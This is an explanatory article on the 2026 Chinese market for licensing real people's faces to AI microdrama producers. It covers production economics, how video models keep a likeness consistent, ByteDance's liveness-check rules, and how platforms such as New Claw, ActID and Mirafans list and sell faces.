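# Selling faces for AI-generated entertainment in China

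## How AI microdramas created a trade in faces

Face licensing is a trade in which people let companies use their likeness in AI-generated video for a fee. It took shape in China in 2026, and most of the demand comes from makers of microdramas, the short serials that hundreds of millions of people there watch on their phones. China's Civil Code gives people control over the use of their recognisable image. They keep that right when they license their likeness, although Chinese media call the practice "selling one's face". The producer pays for permission to use the image in a stated way, for example in one drama or in advertisements for two years. An AI system then generates the performance from photographs, so the person doesn't have to act.

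### Microdramas and the arrival of AI

Microdramas usually have episodes of a minute or two, made for vertical phone screens. A series has around 100 episodes, according to Yicai's *China’s Micro-Dramas Almost Triple Overseas Revenue to USD1.5 Billion in Eight Months*. MIA Market, an Italian trade fair for film and television, dates the industry to 2018. Chinese regulators define the category more broadly. The technology site TechNode reported that rules in force since 1 September 2026 cover every microdrama with episodes shorter than 20 minutes and require a prominent label on each AI-generated episode.

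Microdramas were already a big business before AI came to dominate their production. China Daily (2026) reported official figures for 2025 of 33,000 titles, about 50% more than the year before, with nearly 700 million viewers and a market worth more than 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion).

AI entered microdramas mainly through cartoons. *AI漫剧市场发展趋势洞察* (2026), a market report from the data company 艺恩 (Endata), traces the "comic drama" to July 2021, when the comics platform Kuaikan released 150 works under that name. AI versions, which turn comics, web novels or original stories into serial video, took off at the end of 2024. Drawn characters don't need a real person's face, but lifelike ones were beginning to appear. The Star's *AI rewrites China's drama scene* (2025) described a fantasy serial, *Strange Mirror of Mountains and Seas*, that had passed 50 million views with human-looking characters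 made by AI.

In February 2026 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese version Douyin, released Seedance 2.0, a model that turns written prompts into video. It could produce a multi-shot sequence in about 60 seconds, according to Xinhua's *AI Redefines China's Booming Micro Drama Industry* (2026). By mid-March the business magazine Caixin (2026) had reported that such models cut the time needed to make a short drama to under five days, and the cost to about a tenth of the usual amount.

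Live-action producers suffered a second setback in late February, when Hongguo, ByteDance's microdrama app, cancelled its guaranteed deals with mid-tier live-action companies. It had offered contractors 200,000 to 350,000 yuan a title in 2025. These details come from an AI-generated digest that accompanies Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026), so they deserve some caution. According to the same digest, a live-action series in 2025 needed a crew of nearly 40 and a budget of 300,000 to 400,000 yuan, while a team of fewer than ten can now make an AI series for under 100,000 yuan, and some cost less than 20,000. A production company in Xi'an gave Xinhua a somewhat higher figure of just over 100,000 yuan, "with virtually nothing spent on actors".

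Actors quickly lost work to AI microdramas. In Hengdian, a film-studio town in Zhejiang province, Cheng Qiao had been earning 800 to 1,500 yuan a day in short dramas in 2025, but the work disappeared after the Lunar New Year, Caixin reported. Many performers therefore had a reason to offer their faces to producers, who now had a use for them.

### How many dramas, and how many of them AI

The China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, counted about 128,000 new microdramas in the first quarter of 2026, over 95% of them AI-generated (Lv, Liu and colleagues, *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers*, 2026). Most coverage repeats the 128,000 figure, which is nearly four times the output of all of 2025.

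Wang Xiaoliang, who heads the broadcasting regulator's department for online programmes, gave a later count at a press conference on 17 September. He said 430,000 microdramas were released in the first eight months of the year, 13 times the 2025 total, and more than 90% of them were AI dramas, according to *广电总局：前8个月上线微短剧中AI剧超九成* (白, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. His comparison agrees with China Daily's figure of 33,000 for 2025.

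Another widely published count conflicts with these. TechNode gives 367,000 microdramas for the first half of the year and an AI share of just over 74%, and the Taiwanese technology site 電腦王阿達 credits the same industry association. Those figures imply that producers had released roughly 95,000 titles without AI by the end of June, while the regulator's imply fewer than 43,000 by the end of August. A running total of releases can't shrink, so the sources must be classifying titles differently.

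The trouble may be that sources define AI dramas differently. Lv and colleagues describe the dramas in the first-quarter share as "AI-generated", MIA Market describes the same dramas as made "with the support of AI models", and the Lowy Institute's *Losing face?* describes them as using AI somewhere in production. A live-action romance with one dragon made with AI would meet the last two definitions but not the first. Some sources also count cartoons together with lifelike AI dramas, while others count them separately. The headline totals don't isolate the lifelike dramas, which are the ones that matter to anyone hoping to sell a face.

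Releasing a drama doesn't guarantee an audience, either. Lv and colleagues cite figures from the research firm DataEye showing that Douyin added 44,200 new AI dramas in April, of which 267 passed 100 million views.

### Why a producer would pay for a real face

A video model will invent a face without anyone's permission, so the demand for real ones needs some explaining.

AI-invented faces tend to look alike. In August, Hongguo told creators to stop using highly similar faces across productions and announced a campaign against overused AI faces (Lu, 2026, *China's short-drama platform begins to curb AI's 'one-face-fits-all' problem*). One viewer had complained online that men and women, young and old, all had the same face. A photograph of a real person gives the model more specific features to work from. Camille Yan, marketing chief of ActID, a Shenzhen platform that lists faces for hire,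 said producers want attractive leads but also "distinctive ones like elderly people" (The Next Web, *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces*).

Using a stranger's face without paying for it is also risky. In the spring, RTÉ reported that two people said the makers of *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*, an AI drama on Hongguo, had used their likenesses without consent. ByteDance has since restricted the use of real people's faces in Seedance, according to The New York Times' *How A.I. Is Transforming China's Entertainment Industry*. Platforms such as ActID sell themselves as the safe alternative, where producers can buy a face with a contract instead of using a photograph without permission. Their main selling point is compliance, according to *AI短剧人脸交易与授权风险调查* (2026), a Beijing News (新京报) investigation.

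The pitch is reasonable, but many producers have little reason to accept it. According to The Next Web, one director said that most AI dramas still use wholly synthetic faces because buying a real one is optional and "cost control is what matters most". Contract prices have fallen as low as 200 yuan per finished minute, or 20,000 yuan for a 100-minute series, according to Caixin's digest. If video generation takes more than 95% of the cost, as an animation director told the magazine, less than 1,000 yuan remains for everything else, including faces. On that budget, even 100 yuan for a real face is an added expense when a synthetic one costs nothing.

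Larger studios have more leeway, but also more to lose if Hongguo removes a hit drama. Growth in output hasn't made the business financially comfortable. Lv and colleagues report that revenue at COL Group, a digital content company, rose 43% in 2025 while its net profit fell 176%, partly because of the cost of marketing dramas abroad.

### From chat groups to websites

The trade began in private WeChat groups for film workers, where messages offering 100 yuan (about $15) for a portrait licence for an AI drama occasionally appeared in March and April 2026, according to 新京报. A few trading websites were already online, including ActID, which opened in March, but hardly anyone noticed them. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) dates the first platforms to around May, which is probably closer to when the public discovered them.

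In May, the website of the state broadcaster CCTV carried an investigation by the outlet Haibao News, which found recruitment notices on social media, in actors' chat groups and on local job channels. Applicants supplied half-length, full-length and close-up photographs, signed a licence in person and received about 100 yuan. The Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 later summarised the findings in *AI短劇掀「賣臉」新生意* (2026). In Hong Kong, The Standard's *Action without actors* quoted the short-drama actor Wu Weibin as saying that portrait deals had been circulating in the industry for a while. *Popularity of AI-Generated Short Dramas Sparks “Face Buying” Trend* (Spooky, 2026) covered the deals on the English-language site Oddity Central on 26 June.

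Other outlets, though, picked up the story that Rest of World, a magazine about technology outside the West, published in late July. In The Next Web's retelling, platforms were paying people $15 to $700 to license their likeness. MIA Market credits Rest of World with reporting the trade first, but the May and June coverage came earlier. MIA Market, the Lowy Institute and Tech Brew's *Now available to rent* all drew on the Rest of World report, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm its numbers.

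Chinese news outlets examined the trade more closely over the next three months. *AI货架上的人脸，100元到10000元*, a long feature published by 钛媒体 on 21 August, opens with a woman watching a 15-second sample of her digital double walking around a lecture room in work clothes. CCTV's finance channel covered the business in early September. Later that month, 新京报 reporters posed as buyers and then as sellers on three platforms. They found complete purchase procedures and contract templates, but very few publicly available finished works that used the faces.

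At the 17 September press conference, regulators said they would push platforms to enforce the requirement for permission to use people's faces and voices, according to 央视新闻's *今年前8个月上线微短剧43万部 是去年全年的13倍* (2026).

On 12 October the Southern Metropolis Daily, a Guangzhou newspaper, reported that many people who had listed their faces had received no money. CCTV reported the next day on the platforms' promises of quick income, and Sixth Tone published its own interviews on 15 October. In *Rent your face for AI dramas?*, Li (2026) spoke to a 25-year-old who had considered signing up but decided against it because of security concerns. The autumn reports are the better guide to whether the trade works, because their writers had tried the platforms themselves or talked to people months into a licence. In July, most sellers had only just begun waiting for an order.

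### The $2.3 billion figure

The $2.3 billion sometimes given as the size of the face-licensing industry is very probably a figure for AI dramas as a whole. It is unclear who first gave it in dollars, but the closest match is a DataEye estimate that comic-style AI microdramas were worth 16.8 billion yuan in 2025. Xinhua converted that estimate to $2.44 billion in March 2026, at about 6.9 yuan to the dollar. At the rate of about 7.25 that Yicai used in December 2025, it comes to $2.32 billion, so the exchange rate alone could explain the difference.

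Other estimates are larger. iiMedia Research, a Chinese market research firm, valued animated microdramas at 18.98 billion yuan for 2025. DataEye put AI short dramas at more than 22 billion yuan for the first five months of 2026 alone and perhaps 40 billion for the full year, 愛傳媒 reported. Lv and colleagues, citing the netcasting association, write that the market "reached" 24 billion yuan by the end of May. That figure may be a forecast for all of 2026, since The New York Times, citing Chinese state media, reported an expected total of more than $3 billion for the year, and 24 billion yuan is about $3.5 billion.

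| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataEye, in Xinhua | Comic-style AI microdramas | 2025 | 16.8 |
| iiMedia Research | Animated microdramas | 2025 | 18.98 |
| DataEye, in 愛傳媒 | AI short dramas | January to May 2026 | over 22 |
| Netcasting association, in Lv and colleagues | AI short dramas | Unclear, perhaps all of 2026 | 24 |
| DataEye, in 愛傳媒 | AI short dramas | All of 2026, forecast | 40 |
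| Broadcasting regulator, in China Daily | All microdramas | 2025 | over 100 |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what each row includes. The 2025 estimates cover cartoons and comic-style work, while the 2026 ones appear to include the lifelike dramas that spread after Seedance 2.0. The market was also growing fast. Research firms may also differ over which revenue to count, such as viewers' payments or advertising. The two full-year figures for 2026 are harder to reconcile. DataEye's total for the first five months nearly equals the association's 24 billion, so if both define AI dramas the same way, the association's figure was out of date by early summer. DataEye's own forecast looks conservative, because at the January-to-May pace the year's total would be about 53 billion yuan.

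ActID's sales give a better idea of how much producers spend on faces than the sums above, none of which measures that spending. By the time of the Rest of World report, two productions had licensed about ten faces through the platform, at 99 to 500 yuan an episode. If every face appeared in all 100 episodes of a series at the top price, the total would be 500,000 yuan, or about $74,000.

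## How a photograph becomes a generated character

A producer who licenses a face for an AI microdrama is buying a small set of pictures. The person in them usually supplies only their appearance. A video model and the people who write its instructions supply the movement, expressions and speech, so the person may recognise little of themselves in the result apart from their face.

### Making the reference pictures

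An influencer who signed with Mirafans, the Shanghai platform, went to a studio and turned as a photographer directed. 钛媒体 reported that such a session takes about an hour and produces seven or eight high-resolution pictures of the front, sides and back, enough to build a basic digital double. People who apply online can upload three photographs instead. 新京报 reported that New Claw, the Chengdu platform, photographs every seller in person and turns the pictures into files that buyers can download.

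The angles matter because a photograph taken from the front doesn't show how far the nose projects or how the hair falls at the back. A model that has to turn the head will fill in those details, possibly differently in each clip. A three-view sheet reduces the problem by giving the model matched front, side and back pictures of the person, so it has a reference for most directions.

AI can make the sheet too. When 新京报 reporters noticed that some people listed on Mirafans looked AI-generated, the platform replied that the influencers' photographs varied in style, so it had used AI to produce three-view sheets for display. A sheet made this way looks consistent, but if the platform started from a few selfies, the profile and the back of the head may be made up, and the producer would be paying for a likeness that is accurate only from the front.

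Studio photographs give the producer more control, but a model can generate a character without them. In May 2026 Chu Ting, who runs Mirafans, sent the influencer a sample video starring her digital double and asked whether she would license her face. The influencer replied with little more than "oh", but signed two months later, after an AI version of the actress Joey Wong had appeared in a game advertisement.

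### From the sheet to a scene

A production team can give the reference pictures straight to a video model, along with a description of the scene. Or it can first generate a still image of the character in the right costume and setting, check the face, and have the model animate the still. *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation Guided by Simple yet Effective Spatial-Temporal Decoupled Representations* (2025) compares the two methods. Videos made from a still kept the face closer to the original and matched the written description better, and the method took second place in a 2025 research competition with 18 teams. It also suits a small studio because a bad still costs less to replace than a bad video.

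Written prompts refer to the pictures by number. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the launch announcement for Seedance 2.5, includes a Peking opera scene that uses four pictures, one each for Consort Yu, the Overlord, a warrior and the setting. The prompt then describes the action a few seconds at a time: the Overlord spins, the consort flicks her sleeves, and the warrior enters with a flip. The three character pictures don't have to show any of these movements.

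Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three videos and three audio clips at once, according to *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*, a guide from ComfyUI for users of its program, which links AI tools. Version 2.5, released on 31 July 2026, raised the limits to 30 images, ten videos and ten audio clips. A microdrama often has 20 or 30 characters, so the old limit of nine images was tight for crowd scenes, especially if each character needed more than one.

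The new version also doubled the maximum clip length to 30 seconds. A 100-minute series needs at least 400 clips of 15 seconds, or 200 of 30 seconds, and a face can change with each new clip. Users can extend an existing clip as well, which gives the model the earlier footage to follow.

Many clips fail, so creators generate a shot again and again until they get one they can use. The subtitle of 钛媒体's *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* (2026) calls this a demanding art of "drawing cards", a term from games in which players pay for random prizes. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, published by deeplearning.ai, gives a price of $0.30 per second of Seedance 2.0 video. At that price, 100 minutes would cost $1,800, or roughly 12,000 yuan, if every clip worked the first time. Two attempts at each shot would cost more than the 20,000 yuan that the cheapest production contracts pay for a whole series.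 Chinese studios may well get better prices, but failed clips still add to the cost, so a face that stays the same matters to a producer's budget as well as to viewers.

More ambitious teams spend much of their time on preparation. The three people who made *The Inverse Zone*, a mystery about monsters, spent nearly two months designing its world, characters and visual style, according to *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026). The first three episodes each drew more than a million likes on Douyin. AI generated the images, basic voices and rendered material, while the team controlled the script, character development, camera work and editing. A typical episode cost 4,000 to 5,000 yuan.

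### Three ways to keep a face the same

If the producer has only a text prompt, the face will change from one clip to the next. "A stern woman of about sixty with grey hair" fits millions of people, and the model starts each video from new random noise, so it produces a different woman each time. Producers usually avoid this by generating the face once, saving the picture and using it as a reference for later clips. After that first step, an invented character therefore goes through much the same process as a licensed one.

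When given a reference photograph, the model converts it into numerical features and uses them to generate each frame. The model itself doesn't change, so the producer can switch actors by switching pictures. The model has to follow the photograph closely enough to keep the face from gradually changing, but if it copies too literally, the character keeps the same pose and stare. This balance is difficult to set.

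Much recent research deals with that difficulty. *FaithfulFaces* (2026) describes a component that aligns the features of a face across poses, using a learned dictionary of 4,096 elements. *Spatial-Temporal Decoupled Reference Conditioning for Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows a woman who looks down at a butterfly and then jerks her head up and to the right, taking her face well away from a frontal portrait.

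Other researchers work on the inputs instead. *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation via Training-Free Prompt, Image, and Guidance Enhancement* (2025), the winning entry in the 2025 competition, adjusts the prompt to suit the face and the reference picture to suit the prompt, without retraining the video model. It also selects among several outputs, which automates the practice of drawing cards.

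The third route is to fine-tune a model on photographs of one person. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted version is W + BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shorter side of B and A is 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 values, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The person's appearance is then part of the adapted model, and the producer can generate it by including a chosen word in the prompt.

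Fine-tuning can preserve a person's likeness well at angles that the photographs cover. But each person requires separate training, and the model may learn a shirt or the studio lighting as part of the face. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights or a provider that offers training as a service. A licence to use someone's photographs may not include permission to train on them.

The last two routes are starting to overlap. The still-first method described above uses HyperLoRA, a network that predicts the small addition directly from a person's picture, so the producer gets some of the effect of fine-tuning without a training run for every face.

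| Route | What the producer supplies | Where the likeness is kept | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | A description | Nowhere, until someone saves a picture | A different face each time |
| Reference image | Photographs with each request | In the photographs | Drift when the head turns |
| Fine-tuned model | Photographs for one training run | In the adapted weights | Separate training for each person |

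For a drama with two dozen minor characters, reference images are the obvious choice. The platforms' picture sets suit this method, and few low-budget producers would want to fine-tune two dozen models. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a lead who will appear in hundreds of clips.

### What a face-similarity score means

Researchers usually test how well a method preserves a face by running the video through face-recognition software. The software turns each face into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give pictures of the same person similar vectors. If r is the vector for the reference photograph and f the vector for a frame of the video, their similarity is (r · f) / (|r| |f|), the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the faces belong to different people. The video's score is the average similarity across its frames.

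*MoCA* (2025) uses two versions of this test, FaceSim-Arc and FaceSim-Cur, named after the recognition systems ArcFace and CurricularFace. The scores are useful mainly for comparing methods on the same people and prompts. A score of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model got 60% of the face right, and an average score can be high even if the character looks like a different person for a second.

The difficulty of the prompts also matters, because a character who stares at the camera is easy to keep consistent. The *FaithfulFaces* tests used pictures of 30 people and 20 prompts chosen for large head movements, changes of expression and objects that cover part of the face. *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation via Agentic Enhancement and Semantic Repair* (2026) describes the 2026 edition of the competition, in which each of the 200 tests consisted of one reference image and one prompt. A single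 image is a harder starting point than a seller's full set of studio pictures.

Human ratings show more clearly how a face can go wrong. The user study in *MoCA* includes these scores for three earlier methods, with higher numbers better:

| Method | Resemblance to the reference face | Consistency of identity |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-I2V | 7.27 | 3.51 |
| ID-Animator | 3.11 | 5.21 |
| ConsisID | 7.84 | 7.71 |

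People saw the resemblance in CogVideoX-I2V's videos but thought the identity was unstable, which is unsurprising because the model animates a starting picture. ID-Animator was better at keeping a character's face consistent than at matching the original photograph. A producer inventing a character could accept a weaker likeness, but someone who has paid for a particular face could not. ConsisID did well on both likeness and consistency.

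All three are older research systems, and commercial models have since improved. A 钛媒体 reviewer who tried Seedance 2.5 found it steadier over longer clips but still weak on details (*Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？*, 2026).

### Adding a voice and a performance

Seedance 2.0 generates video and sound together, including lip-synced speech. The voice doesn't have to be based on that of the person who licensed the face. A producer can supply a recording as a reference or let the model generate a voice.

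A model that generates a character's voice from a photograph may reproduce the real person's voice. In February 2026 Pan Tianhong, the founder of the tech outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photograph of himself without a voice recording and got back audio nearly identical to his real voice, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). A photograph contains very little information about a voice, so the model had most likely learned to associate his face with his voice from videos he had published. If so, this is less likely to happen to a seller who has never appeared online.

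In August the voice actor Ma Zhengyang complained that a drama and its advertisements used a voice very similar to his. The producer answered that Jimeng, ByteDance's AI creation app, had generated the voice automatically and that nobody had trained it on his voice, 钛媒体 reported.

Producers can now also handle sound separately. Seed Audio 1.5, which arrived in Jimeng shortly before December, turns text, video, pictures and audio into up to six minutes of sound at a time, including dialogue for several characters, effects and music. It accepts six reference recordings and can redub videos in 30 languages, according to 智东西's *实测音频版Seedance！6分钟影视级声景直出，已上线即梦* (2026). Producers can therefore give one face different voices in different markets.

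The performance is harder to get right. Chu Ting told 钛媒体 that she can imagine actors becoming "acting teachers" for their own doubles, because a model has no information about how a particular person laughs, cries or gets angry. An actor could adjust the prompts and record movements for the model to follow. Most face licences don't involve this work, which would take more effort than posing for eight photographs and would let trained performers sell a skill that a passer-by doesn't have.

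Xiao Haiping, a film director who worked on an AI microdrama in 2026, thinks AI can reach 70% or 80% of an acting performance. He told China News Service (2026) that digital people can follow directions about where to stand and move, but that complex emotion still needs a human director. His percentage is an impression, and the face-similarity tests can't check it. Those tests rely on recognition software, which is designed to identify a person whatever their expression, so a character can score highly even if the acting is bad.

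### Why invented faces look alike

An employee of an AI drama company in Hangzhou said in 潮新闻's *开价数百到上千元 AI短剧催生“买脸”生意* (2026) that studios either generate a face from a prompt or remodel a photograph of a real person. The employee said the same faces keep turning up because the AI's stock of images is limited. More precisely, a model learns which features tend to go with which words rather than choosing faces from a stock, so a vague request for a beautiful young woman tends to produce a typical face. Thousands of studios using a few popular models and similar prompts will therefore get similar-looking women.

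Older characters also look alike. Lu compared the middle-aged heroines of several AI dramas, including *Mother-in-Law's Awakening* and *Twilight in Later Years*, and found similar straight eyebrows, large double eyelids, smiles and crying faces.

In a notice against look-alike faces, which Lu reported on 17 August 2026, Hongguo asked creators to check their work and promptly change or replace anything that broke the rule. Its promised campaign would also cover repetitive character designs and unauthorised source material. 钛媒体 dates the platform's first call for more varied faces to July, so the policy may be a few weeks older than most of the coverage.

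Invented faces can also resemble celebrities. Tan Runhua, a partner in a company that has made more than a thousand cheap AI dramas, told 钛媒体 that since the Lunar New Year, platforms had sent back 10% to 20% of its projects over suspected likenesses. His team often couldn't see the resemblance until the platform named the star. The team could regenerate a minor character, but in the worst case the face was the lead's and the company had to abandon the whole drama.

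A real photograph helps with both problems because it supplies details that a short prompt leaves out, such as an uneven jaw or a particular pattern of wrinkles. Ordinary and older faces are especially useful because they differ more from the leads the model usually generates. The director Chen Shi told 潮新闻 that licensed faces mostly go to supporting characters, and that a drama may have only five or six leads but needs a dozen to more than twenty supporting characters.

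The makers of the drama *Baoqing Wharf* captured the faces of 37 local people in three days. Most microdramas have fewer than 37 characters. Capturing about 12 people a day is feasible if each session takes an hour or less. A studio can thus fill a story set in one place with people who look like locals, without hiring them as extras for a shoot.

Hongguo's rule doesn't require real people, though. A studio can instead write more specific prompts or blend several faces into a new one, although blending raises other legal questions. Using a licensed face could even break the same rule if its owner sold it to dozens of productions. Lu cites a viewer who complained online that AI characters all seemed to make the same expressions when they spoke, and a photograph won't fix that because it doesn't supply new expressions. 钛媒体 also noted that a paid licence doesn't guarantee approval, because the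 platform judges for itself whom a character resembles.

### What video tools allow

ByteDance began restricting the use of real faces within days of the Pan Tianhong video. On 9 February 2026, Jimeng's operators announced that users could no longer upload photographs or videos of realistic-looking people as references. Anyone who wanted to make an avatar of themselves in Jimeng or in Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot app, now had to supply a fresh recording of their face and voice first.

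ByteDance set similar restrictions abroad when it brought Seedance 2.0 to its editing app CapCut in March. Users could not make videos from pictures or footage containing real faces, according to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026). The Next Web (2026) described this as a direct response to the previous month's deepfake controversy. In August, ByteDance added further safeguards after a dispute with Hollywood studios over copyrighted characters and famous actors' likenesses, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026).

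Developers and users of connected tools, at least, now have a permitted way to use real people's likenesses. In ComfyUI, the user uploads a portrait and receives a link from ByteDance. The person in the portrait opens the link on a phone or computer and completes a liveness check, which takes less than a minute and is meant to show that a real person is present and matches the picture. ByteDance then issues one code for the person and another for the image. When the user uploads new pictures of the same person with the person's code, ByteDance compares the faces and normally skips the liveness check.

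Seedance 2.5 has the same rules as 2.0, according to August 2026 documentation from APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models. Neither version accepts a realistic photograph of a real person, either as a reference or as the first frame of a video, until the person in it has passed the liveness check.

A producer who wants to use a licensed face in Seedance therefore needs some cooperation from its owner after obtaining the photographs. New Claw confirms sellers' identities with a liveness check when they register, but ByteDance's system requires its own. A platform could have each seller complete both checks on the same day. A producer who bought three photographs through a chat group for 100 yuan may have to find the seller again or use a video model with looser rules.

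Invented people are easier to use than real ones. ComfyUI tells users that an AI-generated portrait needs no verification, although ByteDance's servers may still reject it if they classify it as protected content. APIYI warns that the system can misclassify a realistic invented person as real, and advises users to register the picture before generating video. A studio can register the picture without contacting anyone, which gives it a reason besides price to invent its characters.

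## How a face is listed and bought on a platform

A face-licensing platform works much like an online shop, except that the person pictured usually has to approve the sale. Sellers prove their identity, supply pictures, agree to terms and wait for the platform to review the listing. The Beijing Daily (2026), in *“卖脸”容易注销难！记者实测AI人脸授权乱象*, found this sequence on all four platforms where it signed up as an ordinary person. 王 (2026), in *“3天赚上千元” 普通人“卖脸兼职”真的可行吗？*, found much the same in a test for China National Radio. The platforms differ more in how they check buyers and how much sellers learn about a job before agreeing to it.

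New Claw is the platform most like ordinary online shopping. The company used to be a production house, but AI wrecked that business, according to The Next Web. Yu Zilin founded the platform in April 2026. Its buyers are mainly drama and advertising companies, and most sellers are professional actors or online streamers, according to 快科技's *AI时代真人脸更值钱了！一银行职员3天卖脸7次赚2500元* (2026).

### Listing a face on New Claw

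The seller first enters a name, an identity card number and a phone number. New Claw checks that all three belong to the same person and rejects the application if they don't. The seller then passes a liveness test, signs a consent form for sensitive personal information, fills in a profile and books a photo session.

Of the three platforms that 新京报 tried in September, only New Claw required sellers to visit a capture point in person. This makes it much harder to list a stranger's photographs than a simple upload would. By October New Claw had 14 capture points in 11 cities, including Chongqing, Hangzhou, Chengdu, Wuhan and Qingdao, according to the Southern Metropolis Daily. Sellers who live elsewhere have to travel, and the fare could use up most of what they earn from a first order.

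New Claw also helps the seller generate sample pictures in different styles and roles, which give a director some idea of how, for example, a bank clerk would look as a general. 快科技 compares these samples to the photos online shoppers post of themselves wearing what they bought.

The finished listing shows the person from several angles and gives the resolution, format and size of the files. It also describes the person's features and labels their temperament, such as "aloof" or "upright", and the work they suit, which can include dramas, game modelling and livestreams by digital hosts. It doesn't reveal who the person is. Sellers choose their own price, but New Claw sets a minimum of 500 yuan to keep them from undercutting each other.

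Sellers also choose what a character with their face may do. New Claw lists sensitive kinds of scene separately, and a buyer may use only those that the seller has ticked. They include:

- villains
- death scenes
- emotional intimacy
- revealing clothes
- "passion scenes", which are more explicit than the intimate ones
- comedy that makes the character ugly, mocks them or has them play the opposite sex

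The Southern Metropolis Daily looked through a random batch of listings and found that quite a few people, young and old, had refused death scenes.

These categories can cover more than a seller might expect. The Beijing Daily read an unnamed platform's agreement, which used nearly the same headings. "Villain" covered gangsters, spies and people having affairs, and "death" covered suicide and playing a corpse. Another platform in the same test asked sellers only which industries they wanted to avoid, such as medicine, finance or restaurants, so they still didn't know whether they might play a murderer.

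### Buying a face on New Claw

New Claw sells four kinds of licence:

| Use | Length | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television advertising | Two years | One project |
| Print modelling | Two years | One project, up to 50 pictures |
| Films and dramas | Permanent | One title |
| Games and animation | Permanent | One title |

A permanent licence lets a producer keep a finished drama online without renewing the rights to every face in it, but not reuse those faces in another drama. In a statement on 8 October, New Claw said a licence for one project doesn't extend to sequels, side stories or other derivative works, and that a new use or a new user needs fresh permission. The company added that its current licences don't cover training AI models.

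The one-project rule helps explain New Claw's best-known success story, in which an advertising company bought a bank employee's face seven times in three days. If the company was making seven advertisements, it would have needed seven licences.

Buyers can filter the catalogue and either license a face immediately or add it to a shopping cart. The price depends on the use. 新京报 found one person listed at 6,000 yuan whose permanent licences for dramas and games cost 10,000 yuan.

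The buyer pays first and submits details of the intended use. New Claw then texts the seller, who has 24 hours to confirm. If the seller agrees, the platform generates a licence document and lets the buyer download the files. If the seller refuses or doesn't answer, the platform's staff arrange a full refund.

A day is a long wait for a studio that finishes a drama in less than five days. A studio that wants a dozen supporting faces also needs a dozen people to answer their messages, and has to replace anyone who doesn't.

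At least one producer thinks these steps should happen in a different order. A Mr Zheng, who heads AI production at a film company, told 王 that a producer should first contact the person and explain which project the face is for. The production team should then try the face in the project, and the two sides should exchange materials and sign a contract only after the director is satisfied. On New Claw, the director has to judge from the listing and its sample pictures, because the full files arrive after payment. This is quicker, but the buyer takes a greater risk that the face won't suit the part.

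It is also unclear how free sellers are to refuse an order. Under the agreement that the Beijing Daily read, sellers can't refuse individual requests within the scenes they have ticked, unless a listed exception applies. The agreement may be New Claw's, given the similar headings. If so, the 24-hour confirmation gives sellers less choice than the order page suggests.

### Approval for each project on ActID

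Sellers on ActID upload pictures of both sides of their identity card, supply their own portraits, choose a stage name and state their preferences. After a review, the platform creates a profile for a "digital actor" and lists it.

Liu Xiao, whom the Southern Metropolis Daily calls the founder and the Beijing Daily a co-founder, described a series of agreements. The seller first gives separate consent to the processing of sensitive information and signs terms on where the pictures came from and what ActID may do as an agent. After uploading the pictures, the seller confirms which ones are in the package and which version it is. ActID then issues a "digital actor certificate", which only records that the person is in the catalogue and does not give producers permission to use the face.

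A producer needs a purchase agreement for a particular project, and the seller can accept by signing a confirmation that covers only that project. ActID issues a second certificate once the producer meets the payment conditions and the project passes any necessary review. Producers must also send the script before they get the full set of pictures, Liu told the Beijing Daily. An ActID seller should therefore know much more about a role than someone who ticked a box for villains several months earlier.

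The catalogue contains only low-resolution, watermarked pictures, which Liu said users can't directly copy or save. Someone could still photograph the screen, but the result would be poor and watermarked. A video model needs only a few reference pictures, so a catalogue of clear, unmarked portraits would give away much of what the platform is trying to sell.

Liu also said that companies have to pass a business check before they can see the catalogue. But when reporters from 新京报 logged in as producers, they could filter the catalogue by sex, style and age and open profiles without a check. ActID asked them to verify their identity only when they clicked to sign a contract. The full files were also behind this check. An individual could qualify with an identity card, while a company had to supply its business licence and details of the person handling the purchase. Liu may have been describing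 the rules for companies, or the rules may have changed in the week between the two articles.

Each profile shows the person's preferred roles, the content they refuse, their price and the number of jobs they have done. Most prices were in the hundreds of yuan, but a few people asked for 99,999 yuan per use. ActID didn't explain whether those were test entries. The platform listed three people aged 16 or 17, even though its consent document excluded anyone under 18.

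### Mirafans and its sales contact

Mirafans recruits many of its faces from social media, where they may already have an audience. Yan Ziqi, a campus influencer with several hundred thousand followers, told the Southern Metropolis Daily that joining meant uploading a three-view sheet through a mini-program, adding basic information, verifying identity, and reading and signing the agreement.

Mirafans also checks whether the applicant owns the rights to the likeness. It asks for separate consent to the purposes, scope and length of use. It then issues an electronic authorisation, which also records the territory and how the money will be split. The face then appears in a public gallery with its licensing status. According to Mirafans, sellers can manage or withdraw that status, and they have the final say over the content.

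On 9 October, every face in the gallery had the same reference prices: 1,000 yuan for a drama, 500 yuan a month for online retail and 1,500 yuan for a television-style commercial. Buyers and sellers agree on the actual price when they confirm an order. The monthly rate suits an online shop that needs a model for one season, whereas New Claw's advertising licence runs for two years.

Mirafans also runs a joint catalogue, Huimeng Xingxiang (绘梦·星相), with Huimeng Workshop (绘梦工坊), a platform for making AI comic dramas. People set their own prices in this catalogue. One influencer with 464,000 followers was asking for 500 yuan, while another with 154,000 was asking for 2,000.

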